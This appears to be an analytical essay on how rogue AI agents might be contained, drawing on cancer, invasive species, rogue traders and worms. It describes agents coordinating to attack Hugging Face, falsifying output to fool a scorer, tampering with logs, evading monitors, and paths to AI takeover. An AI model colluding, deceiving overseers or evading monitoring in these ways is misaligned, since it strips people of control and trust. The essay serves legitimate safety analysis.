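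The agents on the message board did enforce some rules. They developed ways to put work on hold, veto a plan and claim ownership of a task. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had sent a message. They also corrected factual errors. When one agent predicted on very little evidence that their computers were about to reset, others soon showed that it was wrong. But these rules mostly protected the group's shared project, and agents seldom used them to stop one another from attacking outsiders, so the ability to police and the willingness to cooperate can both serve a group of defectors.

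Even so, the group was disorderly. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Defenders could exploit such weaknesses, for instance by posting false messages, though that would be harder if the agents signed their messages.

The damage one faulty agent can do to a team depends partly on how the team is organised. In experiments published in 2025, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues made one agent introduce errors into its team's work on tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent supervised others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other arrangements. Adding an agent to inspect messages, or letting agents challenge one another's work, recovered much of the loss. These teams had a correct answer to check against and no reason to prefer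 the wrong one, so the results apply better to mistakes than to the Hugging Face attack, where the bad idea appealed to almost everybody.

### An immune system of monitoring agents

Because agents can organise within hours, some people propose an "immune system" of AI agents that would watch the others and respond when they misbehave. Its proponents admit it would be imperfect. It resembles LeCun's AI police, except that the monitors would work continuously inside the systems they protect instead of waiting for a rogue AI to appear.

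Hugging Face's experience partly supports it. Language models helped the company find the attack, and its analysis agents then worked through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct it. OpenAI plans to use much more computing power for models that read agents' reasoning as they work. It also says that the safeguards on its public products would have classified this activity as unsafe, but it had reduced them for the test. That claim is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement, made after the event.

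Even a weak monitor would probably detect a large group if its chances of flagging each member were independent. With a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 attackers, it would flag at least one 99.9% of the time. Recruiting hundreds of helpers would then expose a rogue agent, just as adding members exposes a human conspiracy. But if the monitor misses every attacker for the same reason, as one built on the attackers' own model might, a larger group is no easier to catch.

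The attackers may also alter what the monitor sees. At least 96 of the transcripts METR studied, about 7%, contained output that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. More skilful falsification would be harder to find, so these cases don't reliably show how much there was. Monitors would need records that agents cannot change, for the same reason Barings needed the exchange's figures as well as Leeson's.

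Close monitoring is expensive too. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, examining 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. Even so, METR's analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. Less thorough routine monitoring could cost far less, but it would presumably miss more.

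Detection also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. Staff investigated the alert of 27 June and found the message board, but the test continued. A monitor that could stop a test by itself might have prevented what followed. A false alarm would have wasted some of OpenAI's computing time and delayed a result. Giving a monitor that power would be riskier where agents run a hospital or a power grid, because an unnecessary shutdown could do serious harm, and a rogue agent could learn to trigger one as an attack.

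## Which features decided the cases, and which of them AI systems share

The table compares the cases. Defenders count as independent if no single error or trick can defeat them all at once. Most entries are rough judgements, because few of the cases have comparable measurements.

| Case | Speed relative to response | Detectability | Defenders' coordination and incentives | Independence of defenders | Harm one unit can do | Outcome |
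|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant cells | Usually slow; defences act all the time | Varies; many tumour cells resemble healthy ones | Strong; cells depend on the same body | Partial; three limits rely on p53 | Very little | Most lines stay harmless, some kill |
| Egg-laying honeybee workers | Slow; most eggs disappear within a day | High | Strong | Many workers, probably similar cues | Very little | Almost no workers' sons survive |
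| Cape bee clone | Fast; up to 200 eggs a day | Low; hosts remove few of the eggs | Hosts gain by policing, but beekeepers spread the clone | Low; the same signals fool most hosts | One colony, through offspring | Colonies collapse, the host subspecies survives |
| Yeast cheats | Days; nobody responds | Low; numbers look normal | None | No active defenders | Very little | Mixed populations persist but die after shocks |
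| Rabbits in Australia | Fast; effective control took 91 years | High | Local killing and fences | Unclear | Very little | Still widespread |
| Brown tree snake on Guam | Slow, but identification took over 30 years | Low | Weak until biologists knew the cause | Low; biologists suspected other causes | Little | Guam lost ten of 12 forest bird species |
| *Caulerpa*, Mediterranean | Years ahead of the response | High | Slow, across six countries | Unclear | Very little | 131 square kilometres by 2000, some later decline |
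| *Caulerpa*, California | Treatment began within 17 days | High | Strong | Unclear | Very little | Eradication |
| Barings | Losses quadrupled in two months | Low; false records | Weak; managers accepted explanations | Low; most relied on Leeson's figures | The whole firm | Bank failed |
| Société Générale | Bank found the last position within three weeks | Low; false trades | Weak before discovery, strong after | Low; checkers relied on Kerviel | Billions of euros | Bank survived |
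| Knight Capital | 45 minutes, too fast for staff | Early emails, but no alarm | Weak | Nobody checked the update | The whole firm | Investors rescued it |
| Lone attackers | Preparation often gives police time | Often high, through leakage | Police and families can both act | Fairly high; separate witnesses | Usually few deaths, 77 in Norway | Police foil many, states survive |
| Slammer worm | Minutes, against an hour | High | Quick blocking, slow patching | Low; the same unpatched flaw | Very little | Most vulnerable computers infected, internet recovered |
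| Conficker worm | Months | High | Strong on web addresses, weak on cleaning | Moderate | Very little | Creators lost most control, infections remained |
| Hugging Face attack | Hours to organise, days to stop | OpenAI misread the signs | Weak at OpenAI; no agent warned a human | Low; about 95% of attackers ran on one model | Unclear; hundreds took part | Agents broke in, then lost access |

### Three matched pairs

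Fifteen hand-picked cases cannot show how much each of five features matters. Even if every feature were a yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, more than twice the number of cases. Pairs of similar cases are better evidence, because fewer differences could explain why their outcomes diverged.

Honeybee workers destroy nearly all of each other's eggs but few of the parasitic Cape clone's. The defenders are similar in both cases and have more to gain from stopping the clone, so strong incentives do not make up for poor recognition. Better recognition might still not be enough, because the clone also lays far more eggs. If a parasite laid 20,000, hosts would have to destroy more than 99.995% of them to leave her with less than one surviving daughter on average.

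The main difference between the *Caulerpa* cases was when people acted. During its first six years in the Mediterranean, the alga doubled about every five months. At that rate, it would grow by about 8% in the 17 days that California took to begin treatment, and more than fivefold in a year. The Californians could probably still have succeeded after a few months, at greater cost, but not after 16 years. They also had an enclosed lagoon and a poison that worked. Australians could easily see their rabbits but had nothing comparable to use against them.

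Barings and Société Générale had similarly weak checks, but Société Générale could absorb a larger loss and close its position before other traders knew about it. We should therefore measure harm against what a system can absorb.

### What separated containment from collapse

The harm one unit can do probably matters most, because it determines how many chances the defenders get. A body can miss thousands of mutant cells and still stop nearly all of their lineages, but Barings collapsed because it failed to stop one trader, Nick Leeson.

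If a defector has to grow first, stopping it requires somebody to recognise it, have the authority to act and have a method that works, all before it grows too large. In each failure, at least one of these was missing. Biologists on Guam did not recognise the snake, Australians had no effective method against rabbits, and Knight's staff ran out of time. At OpenAI, people saw the message boards but the tests continued.

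Speed alone is a poor predictor of harm. The Slammer worm reached most of its targets in ten minutes but did less lasting damage than the brown tree snake, which spread across Guam over decades. Speed matters relative to how long people take to recognize the threat and act, and on Guam recognition took most of that time.

The evidence is more mixed on whether defenders need to be independent of each other. Barings' checks failed together because they relied on the same source, yet honeybee policing works well though the workers probably use similar cues. Similar defenders can do well for a long time until a defector finds something that fools them all, so a good record is weak evidence that their shared judgement is sound.

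Some cases fit this account badly. Mutant clones can take over much of the oesophagus without harming it, and yeast populations full of cheats look healthy until conditions worsen. Neither case is clearly one of containment or collapse. Most rabbit introductions before Austin's failed without anyone organising a defence, so their failure is little evidence about defenders. Knight's server had no aims, so it is useful evidence about speed but not about deception or deterrence.

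### What carries over to AI

AI systems plausibly share copying speed, mimicry and delegated access with these cases. Large models take time to send, but agents that are already running can recruit each other in minutes. A rogue instance may be indistinguishable from an authorised one because it has the same weights. Companies give agents access to accounts and software, much as banks gave traders access to money.

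An AI could also plan. Of the defectors in the table, only the humans and the AI agents could work out how their defenders operated and change their behavior in response, so cases involving cells, algae and simple worms probably make containment look too easy. But an AI that waits until it has enough copies or authority risks being caught first. If monitors have a 1% chance each week of discovering its preparations, an AI that waits a year has a 41% chance of being caught.

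Shared weights are a second advantage for the rogue. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running on the same model have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents got 67.6% of questions right, no better than a single agent's 70.2%. If the ten agents were only as correlated as different model families are, they would still be worth only about 2.2 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that models from different companies make similar errors because they are trained on much of the same internet text and fine-tuned in similar ways.

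The same problem affects software defence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Mixing models helped, but less than the number of models would suggest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors should measure how similarly models behave, rather than count them, and check whether that similarity predicts when they fail together.

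Defenders also lack a long history with rogue AI, whereas natural selection has tested the body's defences against cancer for millions of years. AI developers can run many more tests in a week than evolution could, but they run only the tests they choose, and a capable AI might recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do.

Defenders also have advantages, although none is automatic. For example, they can keep complete logs, which no immune system has. But Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of a plan to cheat without the scorer detecting it.

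Engineers can design limits instead of waiting for them to evolve. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers say better security controls alone won't be enough. A limit that delays an agent or triggers an alarm can still give operators time to act.

Control of hardware may be the strongest advantage, because every AI needs a computer. How useful that control is depends on whether a dangerous system has already been trained. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once it has, restrictions on training matter less and governments have to concentrate on stopping others from running the system. This is feasible if the system needs a data centre but much harder if it runs on ordinary computers.

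### Can well-behaved AIs copy a rogue's strategy?

Defenders would usually start with far more computers and money than a rogue AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) examined whether such an advantage would last. The assumption is that if an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, has a strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use a comparable strategy to gain about as much influence. They also need their influence to be flexible, because they may not yet know what they want.

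The name comes from games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both would be certain to win. That is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy whatever it did. They would then expect to end up with 99% of the total. They could do better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

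But copying a strategy preserves people's share only if they copy it in time. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1 unit of resources to everyone else's 99, and its resources double every day while theirs stay the same until they copy its method. After three days the rogue has 8 units, or about 7% of the total. After ten days it has 1,024 units, or 91%. If both sides grow at the same rate once the others copy the method, the rogue keeps whatever share it has reached by then. So people still need to respond quickly, even if they start with far more resources.

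The assumption has other exceptions. If people have not solved alignment, they cannot safely let their own AIs do the thinking the rogue's strategy requires. Christiano lists ten more. For example, an AI could threaten to kill people, who may be unable to make an equivalent threat because they are more fragile. In the comments he adds that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed a good idea at the time. Barings did something similar when it kept sending Leeson money.

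The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that deferred to them could share those mistakes, while an unaligned AI exploited them. Christiano replied that people need not choose the strategy themselves, because they could ask their AI to gain influence for them and keep them in control of it. Dai thought this relied on a much broader idea of following someone's wishes than Christiano had used when arguing that such an AI would be safe. This difficulty is serious because the defenders need AIs with enough freedom to compete, but more freedom makes the AIs harder for people to correct.

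Even perfect copying does not help against some threats. If one group can release a virus that kills most people, giving 99 other groups the same ability does not protect anyone. The threat of retaliation might deter an attacker that also had something to lose, but an AI might not be vulnerable to a virus. The copying assumption is therefore more useful where power comes from growth than where one unit can do catastrophic harm.

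### One sufficient route to takeover

Barten and Martin's single-domain argument concerns that second kind of threat. They argue that if an AI can take over by one route, defending all the others won't stop it. In one of their examples, an AI escapes from training and persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon, then threatens to fire it again unless people obey.

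Several imperfect layers of defence can still help along a single route. Suppose a route has four steps and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping the AI at each. It gets through all four about 6% of the time. If it tried 20 such routes independently, it would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. If its first failure exposed it and ended the attack, the figure would stay at 6%. The argument therefore depends partly on whether failed attempts limit further attempts. A worm can try millions of addresses, whereas a lone attacker rarely gets another chance after an arrest.

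Barten and Martin think an AI might attack early, even with poor odds, if it expected its developers to replace it soon. Early failures would then give people useful warnings. But an AI that could wait without losing its chance might produce no warning until its odds were good.

They also argue that the law would hold defenders back. A defensive AI would have to obey the law because a company or government would be responsible for it, while a rogue AI could steal money and break into computers. A private security company could protect its clients but do little on anyone else's machines. Police could act only within their own territory and only after the rogue AI had broken a law, so they might have no grounds to stop one that gained power through legal persuasion. An army could act abroad but might start a war. The rogue AI's owner might also want the takeover to succeed and refuse to help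 stop it.

Having to obey the law is a problem for LeCun's AI police, but it also has benefits. Lawful defenders can raise money openly, hire staff and get help from the authorities. The Conficker Working Group persuaded most of the countries involved to block web addresses, which a group of vigilantes could hardly have done. Such cooperation takes time, so governments would need to agree on emergency powers, with limits, before an attack.

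Owners need less permission to protect their own systems. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical infrastructure, even against a superintelligence. If that protection worked, it would also protect people from a state or company that used an obedient AI to seize power. But the single-domain argument still applies, because the protection would have to cover every route sufficient for a takeover.

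### A coalition of AIs against defectors

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed that AIs with different goals could band together against any one that tried to dominate the rest. He based this partly on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of human groups, in which weapons made physical strength less important and weaker people could unite to stop the strongest from ruling them. Hendrycks called the AI version a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's term for a shared power that keeps order.

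The proposal requires that no AI be stronger than all the others combined. If ten AIs have equal power, nine can probably stop the tenth, but if one has 55% of the power, the other nine may lose even if they all cooperate. Hendrycks acknowledged that power is often this concentrated and that a robust AI might be hard to destroy.

The members also need a reason to resist the rogue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called A-corps, through which AIs could hold assets and trade. AIs that did well under this system would have a reason to defend it, and those that misbehaved could have their assets confiscated by law. Like honeybees, members would police others because they benefited from it.

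Suppose an AI expects to gain 10 units by obeying the law, 1,000 by taking over, and nothing if it tries to take over and fails. A takeover attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1%. Raising the lawful gain to 50 units raises that threshold to 5%. But the AI could spend its assets on preparing a takeover, so raising the lawful gain helps only if it raises the threshold faster than it raises the AI's chance of success.

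Members also have to be independent. If eight of ten members run on one model, a single persuasive argument might lead all eight to go rogue, and the coalition would become the threat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already used their rules mostly to protect a shared project.

The main objection to a coalition of AIs is that it concentrates power. It must be able to defeat any single member, and if its members are more capable than people, it could probably defeat people too. Hendrycks accepted that a coalition would replace the danger from one AI with the danger that the whole system colludes or fails. He still thought a group of AIs with differing goals could plausibly be less risky than a single powerful AI.

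He wanted to make the coalition depend on people but expected competition to weaken that dependence, because AIs could work more efficiently without people. He also advised against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, since rights would make it harder for people to control which AIs spread. That advice conflicts with the case for A-corps, which give AIs a reason to defend the legal order by letting them own part of it.

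## What the frequency of successful defectors can say about AI

Whether a coalition of AIs is worth its dangers depends partly on how likely a lone rogue is to succeed without one. One way to estimate that likelihood is to look at how often defectors have succeeded in the past. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within it a base rate.

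*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends that planners predict a new project's cost by starting from what similar finished projects cost, rather than from their own plans. This is the outside view, while reasoning from the details of the case at hand is the inside view. The paper argues that, with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate. It also says the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent, and a catastrophe caused by a rogue AI would be one.

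### Per cell or per body?

The first difficulty is deciding whether to measure the risk of cancer per body or per cell. About 39 in 100 Americans develop cancer during their lives, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*. Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The human cell count and size distribution*, estimate that a 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells. Dividing the lifetime risk by the number of cells gives a risk of roughly 1 in 10^14 per cell.

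Even "per cell" is ambiguous. About 29 trillion of those cells are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus and cannot start a cancer, so one could leave them out. One could also count every cell the body ever makes. The body replaces about 2 × 10^11 red cells a day, according to *The Red Blood Cell–Liver Axis*, and they account for 65% of all cell turnover, according to *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis*. At those rates, the body makes about 9 × 10^15 cells of all kinds over 80 years.

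| Unit | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|
| Each cell made in 80 years | 4 in 10^17 |
| Each cell present in the body | 1 in 10^14 |
| Each cell with a nucleus | 6 in 10^14 |
| Each American | 4 in 10 |

Dying of cancer is a closer match for a catastrophe than developing it. *Lifetime Risk of Developing or Dying From Cancer*, also from the American Cancer Society, puts the risk of dying of cancer at about 17% for men and 16% for women, so counting deaths instead of cases cuts even the figure per body by more than half.

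If an AI instance corresponds to a cell, a million instances have a total risk of about 1 in 100 million. If a company's whole population of instances corresponds to a body, each company has a risk of 4 in 10. If civilisation corresponds to a body, the risk is also 4 in 10, but there is only one civilisation. If civilisation corresponds to the human species, the risk looks tiny, because cancer has never come close to wiping out humanity.

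The cancer rate per cell can't be applied directly to AI, because it differs between bodies of different sizes. Lynch describes a simple model in which cancer risk is proportional to body mass and to the sixth power of lifespan. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a rock hyrax, its small relative, and lives about three times as long, so the model predicts about 1.4 million times the risk. (Lynch gives 13 million, apparently because of an error in dividing the weights.) Yet about 4.5% of each species get cancer.

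Nunney (2012), in *The real war on cancer*, credits natural selection with strengthening larger animals' defences against cancer. As body size increases, the cancer rate per body therefore stays fairly steady while the rate per cell falls. For AI, the rate of successful defection per instance would be the better guide if developers added instances without changing their safeguards, but the rate for the whole population would be better if they strengthened the safeguards as the number of instances grew.

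The model may be a better unit than either. If training leaves a fault in a model's weights, every instance has it, like an inherited mutation present in every cell. A million well-behaved instances would then be closer to one observation than to a million. Lynch similarly argues that four species with little cancer count as one observation if they inherited their defence from a common ancestor. But if a fault appears only when an instance reads something unusual, each new situation is a separate observation.

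### How small chances add up

Suppose each of n defectors independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of a million defectors independently has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With ten million defectors, it is more than 99.99%. Keeping it to 1% with a million defectors would require each one's chance to be about one in 100 million.

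These figures change a lot if the defectors' chances of success are linked. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the world's defences share a flaw, and each defector has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. Each defector's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance that any of a million succeeds is now only about 1%. If the flaw does exist, about 100 defectors would succeed.

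If one success would be fatal, this seems to make shared flaws preferable to independent ones, provided each defector's average chance of success is the same in both cases. But a shared flaw could easily raise that chance, and so could cooperation, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Defenders can benefit if the million defectors act one after another. If defenders learn enough from the first thousand failures to stop all the rest, the total chance that any defector succeeds is only 0.1%.

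### When nothing has happened yet

No rogue AI has caused a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and that record puts some limit on the risk. If p is the chance of catastrophe in each trial, the usual upper bound is the value of p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of passing without one. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, a shortcut that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

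If 1,000 AIs escaped and none caused a catastrophe, the 95% confidence upper bound on the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.3% per escape. At that rate, the next 1,000 escapes would have a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophe. The same is true for any number of escapes, so a clean record cannot by itself rule out a catastrophe in the same number of future escapes. Showing that the chance was below one in 100 million would take about 300 million escapes without a catastrophe. If the unit is a whole civilisation, there has been at most one trial, and the exact upper bound is 95%.

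Doctors use the same rule for the side effects of drugs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm and how long it followed the patients. Both questions apply to AI, because an escaped system in hiding would count as a harmless escape until it acted.

The bound also assumes that the trials are comparable, and Australia's rabbit importations show how badly that assumption can fail.

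### Missing hosts and missing observers

Records come disproportionately from survivors. If Nunney is right, lineages with weak defences against cancer lost many of their young to it and either evolved stronger defences or died out. Today's animals therefore make large bodies look safer than they were when they first evolved. A society that has just started to run millions of AI agents is in the position of those first large animals, before selection had strengthened their defences.

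Lists of famous cases have the opposite bias, because rogue traders and lone attackers who fail early often leave no public record.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. They apply this argument to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

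If 1,000 worlds each had a 1% chance of extinction per century and another 1,000 each had a 50% chance, about 904 of the safer worlds and about one of the more dangerous worlds would survive ten centuries. Historians in every surviving world would find no past extinctions, so the observed frequency would be zero in both groups.

It is harder to say whether the survivors can learn anything from having survived. Nearly all of them live in safer worlds, which seems a good reason for any one of them to expect safety. But none of them could have observed their own extinction, so perhaps they can learn nothing from its absence. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* challenges some of the more striking claims about this selection effect. The case for expecting safety seems stronger in this example, because the number of survivors depends on the risk.

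The dispute over observer selection matters less for AI than it may seem to, because disasters that leave survivors do appear in the record. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Events that killed 10% were about ten times rarer. All 11 were epidemics, wars or famines. AI has caused nothing comparable, and observer selection does not weaken this as evidence about the systems people have built so far.

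### An attempt to apply biological rates to AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most direct attempt to turn such records into odds for AI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that surpasses people in every area. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of rates, including those for extinctions after humans reached new continents, the effects of invasive mammals, product defects and the outcomes of past inventions. These rates implied a chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

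Much of this range comes from the choice of unit. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant newcomer, the rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight living great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, the others had caused no extinctions. The average rate is about 6% across great apes and 0.1% across some 450 primate species.

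The inventions raise the same problem, because grouping them differently changes the estimated risk tenfold. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical assumption under which the estimated risk after n inventions without an extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). His results ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%. By that formula, the low figure corresponds to about 80 separate inventions and the high one to about seven categories of invention.

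The estimate also depends on the type of average used. For the rates based on newly capable species, the ordinary mean was 6.7% and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest values, was 0.5%.

Averages can also hide extreme cases. In Freitas-Groff's data, each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points on average. The brown tree snake, which isn't a mammal and so isn't in that data, wiped out 10 of Guam's 12 forest bird species.

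Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and says that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried it before. He compares AGI as a whole with a new species, whereas Krueger asks about one rogue AI facing many others. A careful estimate for Krueger's question would need to count defectors that faced defenders of similar ability, and none of these rates is based on such a count.

### Is there any suitable reference class?

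Freitas-Groff defends the outside view by its record elsewhere, citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of exercises for testing and training AI forecasters, also recommend starting with the base rate, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate the forecast.

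A common complaint is that each side will pick the reference class that suits it, which forecasters call "reference class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his results, the risk looks greatest when one focuses on what people have done to other animals.

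Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that extinction from AI has no reference class. Past animal extinctions, they say, are no evidence of whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroid impacts, since scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones.

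Narayanan and Kapoor say that risk estimates made without a reference class or a tested theory are guesses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. We can't use those records to tell who is right, because they come from forecasts of much more common events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that he was worse than a perfect forecaster.

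A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities still makes people accountable and can complement other tools, such as scenario planning. Englander, commenting on a post by Narayanan and Kapoor, pointed out that if nobody can defend an estimate of 10%, nobody can be confident that the risk is negligible either.

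The critics are probably right that no past frequency supports a particular figure for catastrophe. But some of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe have usable reference classes. The UK AI Security Institute could count unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, and companies could record how long they take to notice an intrusion or repair a flaw. Each of these measurements is based on many similar events, though they would need updating as models improved.

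### Combining the analogies with a direct estimate

Someone who finds the analogies partly convincing can combine them with a direct estimate. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, works through the argument premise by premise and, after a rough allowance for outside-view doubts, estimates the risk at more than 10% by 2070.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the analogies apply to AI, and that if they do, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. If they don't apply, a direct model gives 30%. The combined estimate is

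0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.05%.

The analogies contribute only 0.05 percentage points to the estimate. If they implied a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the estimate would still be 15.0%. More research on how often tumours or worms succeed would therefore hardly change it, unless the research also showed whether these cases resemble AI. If the probability that the analogies apply were raised to 90%, the estimate would fall to 3.1%, and at 99% it would fall to 0.4%.

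The 30% is just as open to doubt. If the direct model gave 1%, the combined estimate would be about 0.6%. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, Bostrom argues that the final probability must include the chance that the risk assessment is wrong, and that this chance often dominates when a risk is improbable but severe.

If the yearly risk of catastrophe were 0.1% when the analogies apply and 30% when they don't, five years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that they apply from 50% to about 86%. The estimated risk for the sixth year would fall to 4.4%, provided that AI is no more dangerous that year than in the first five.
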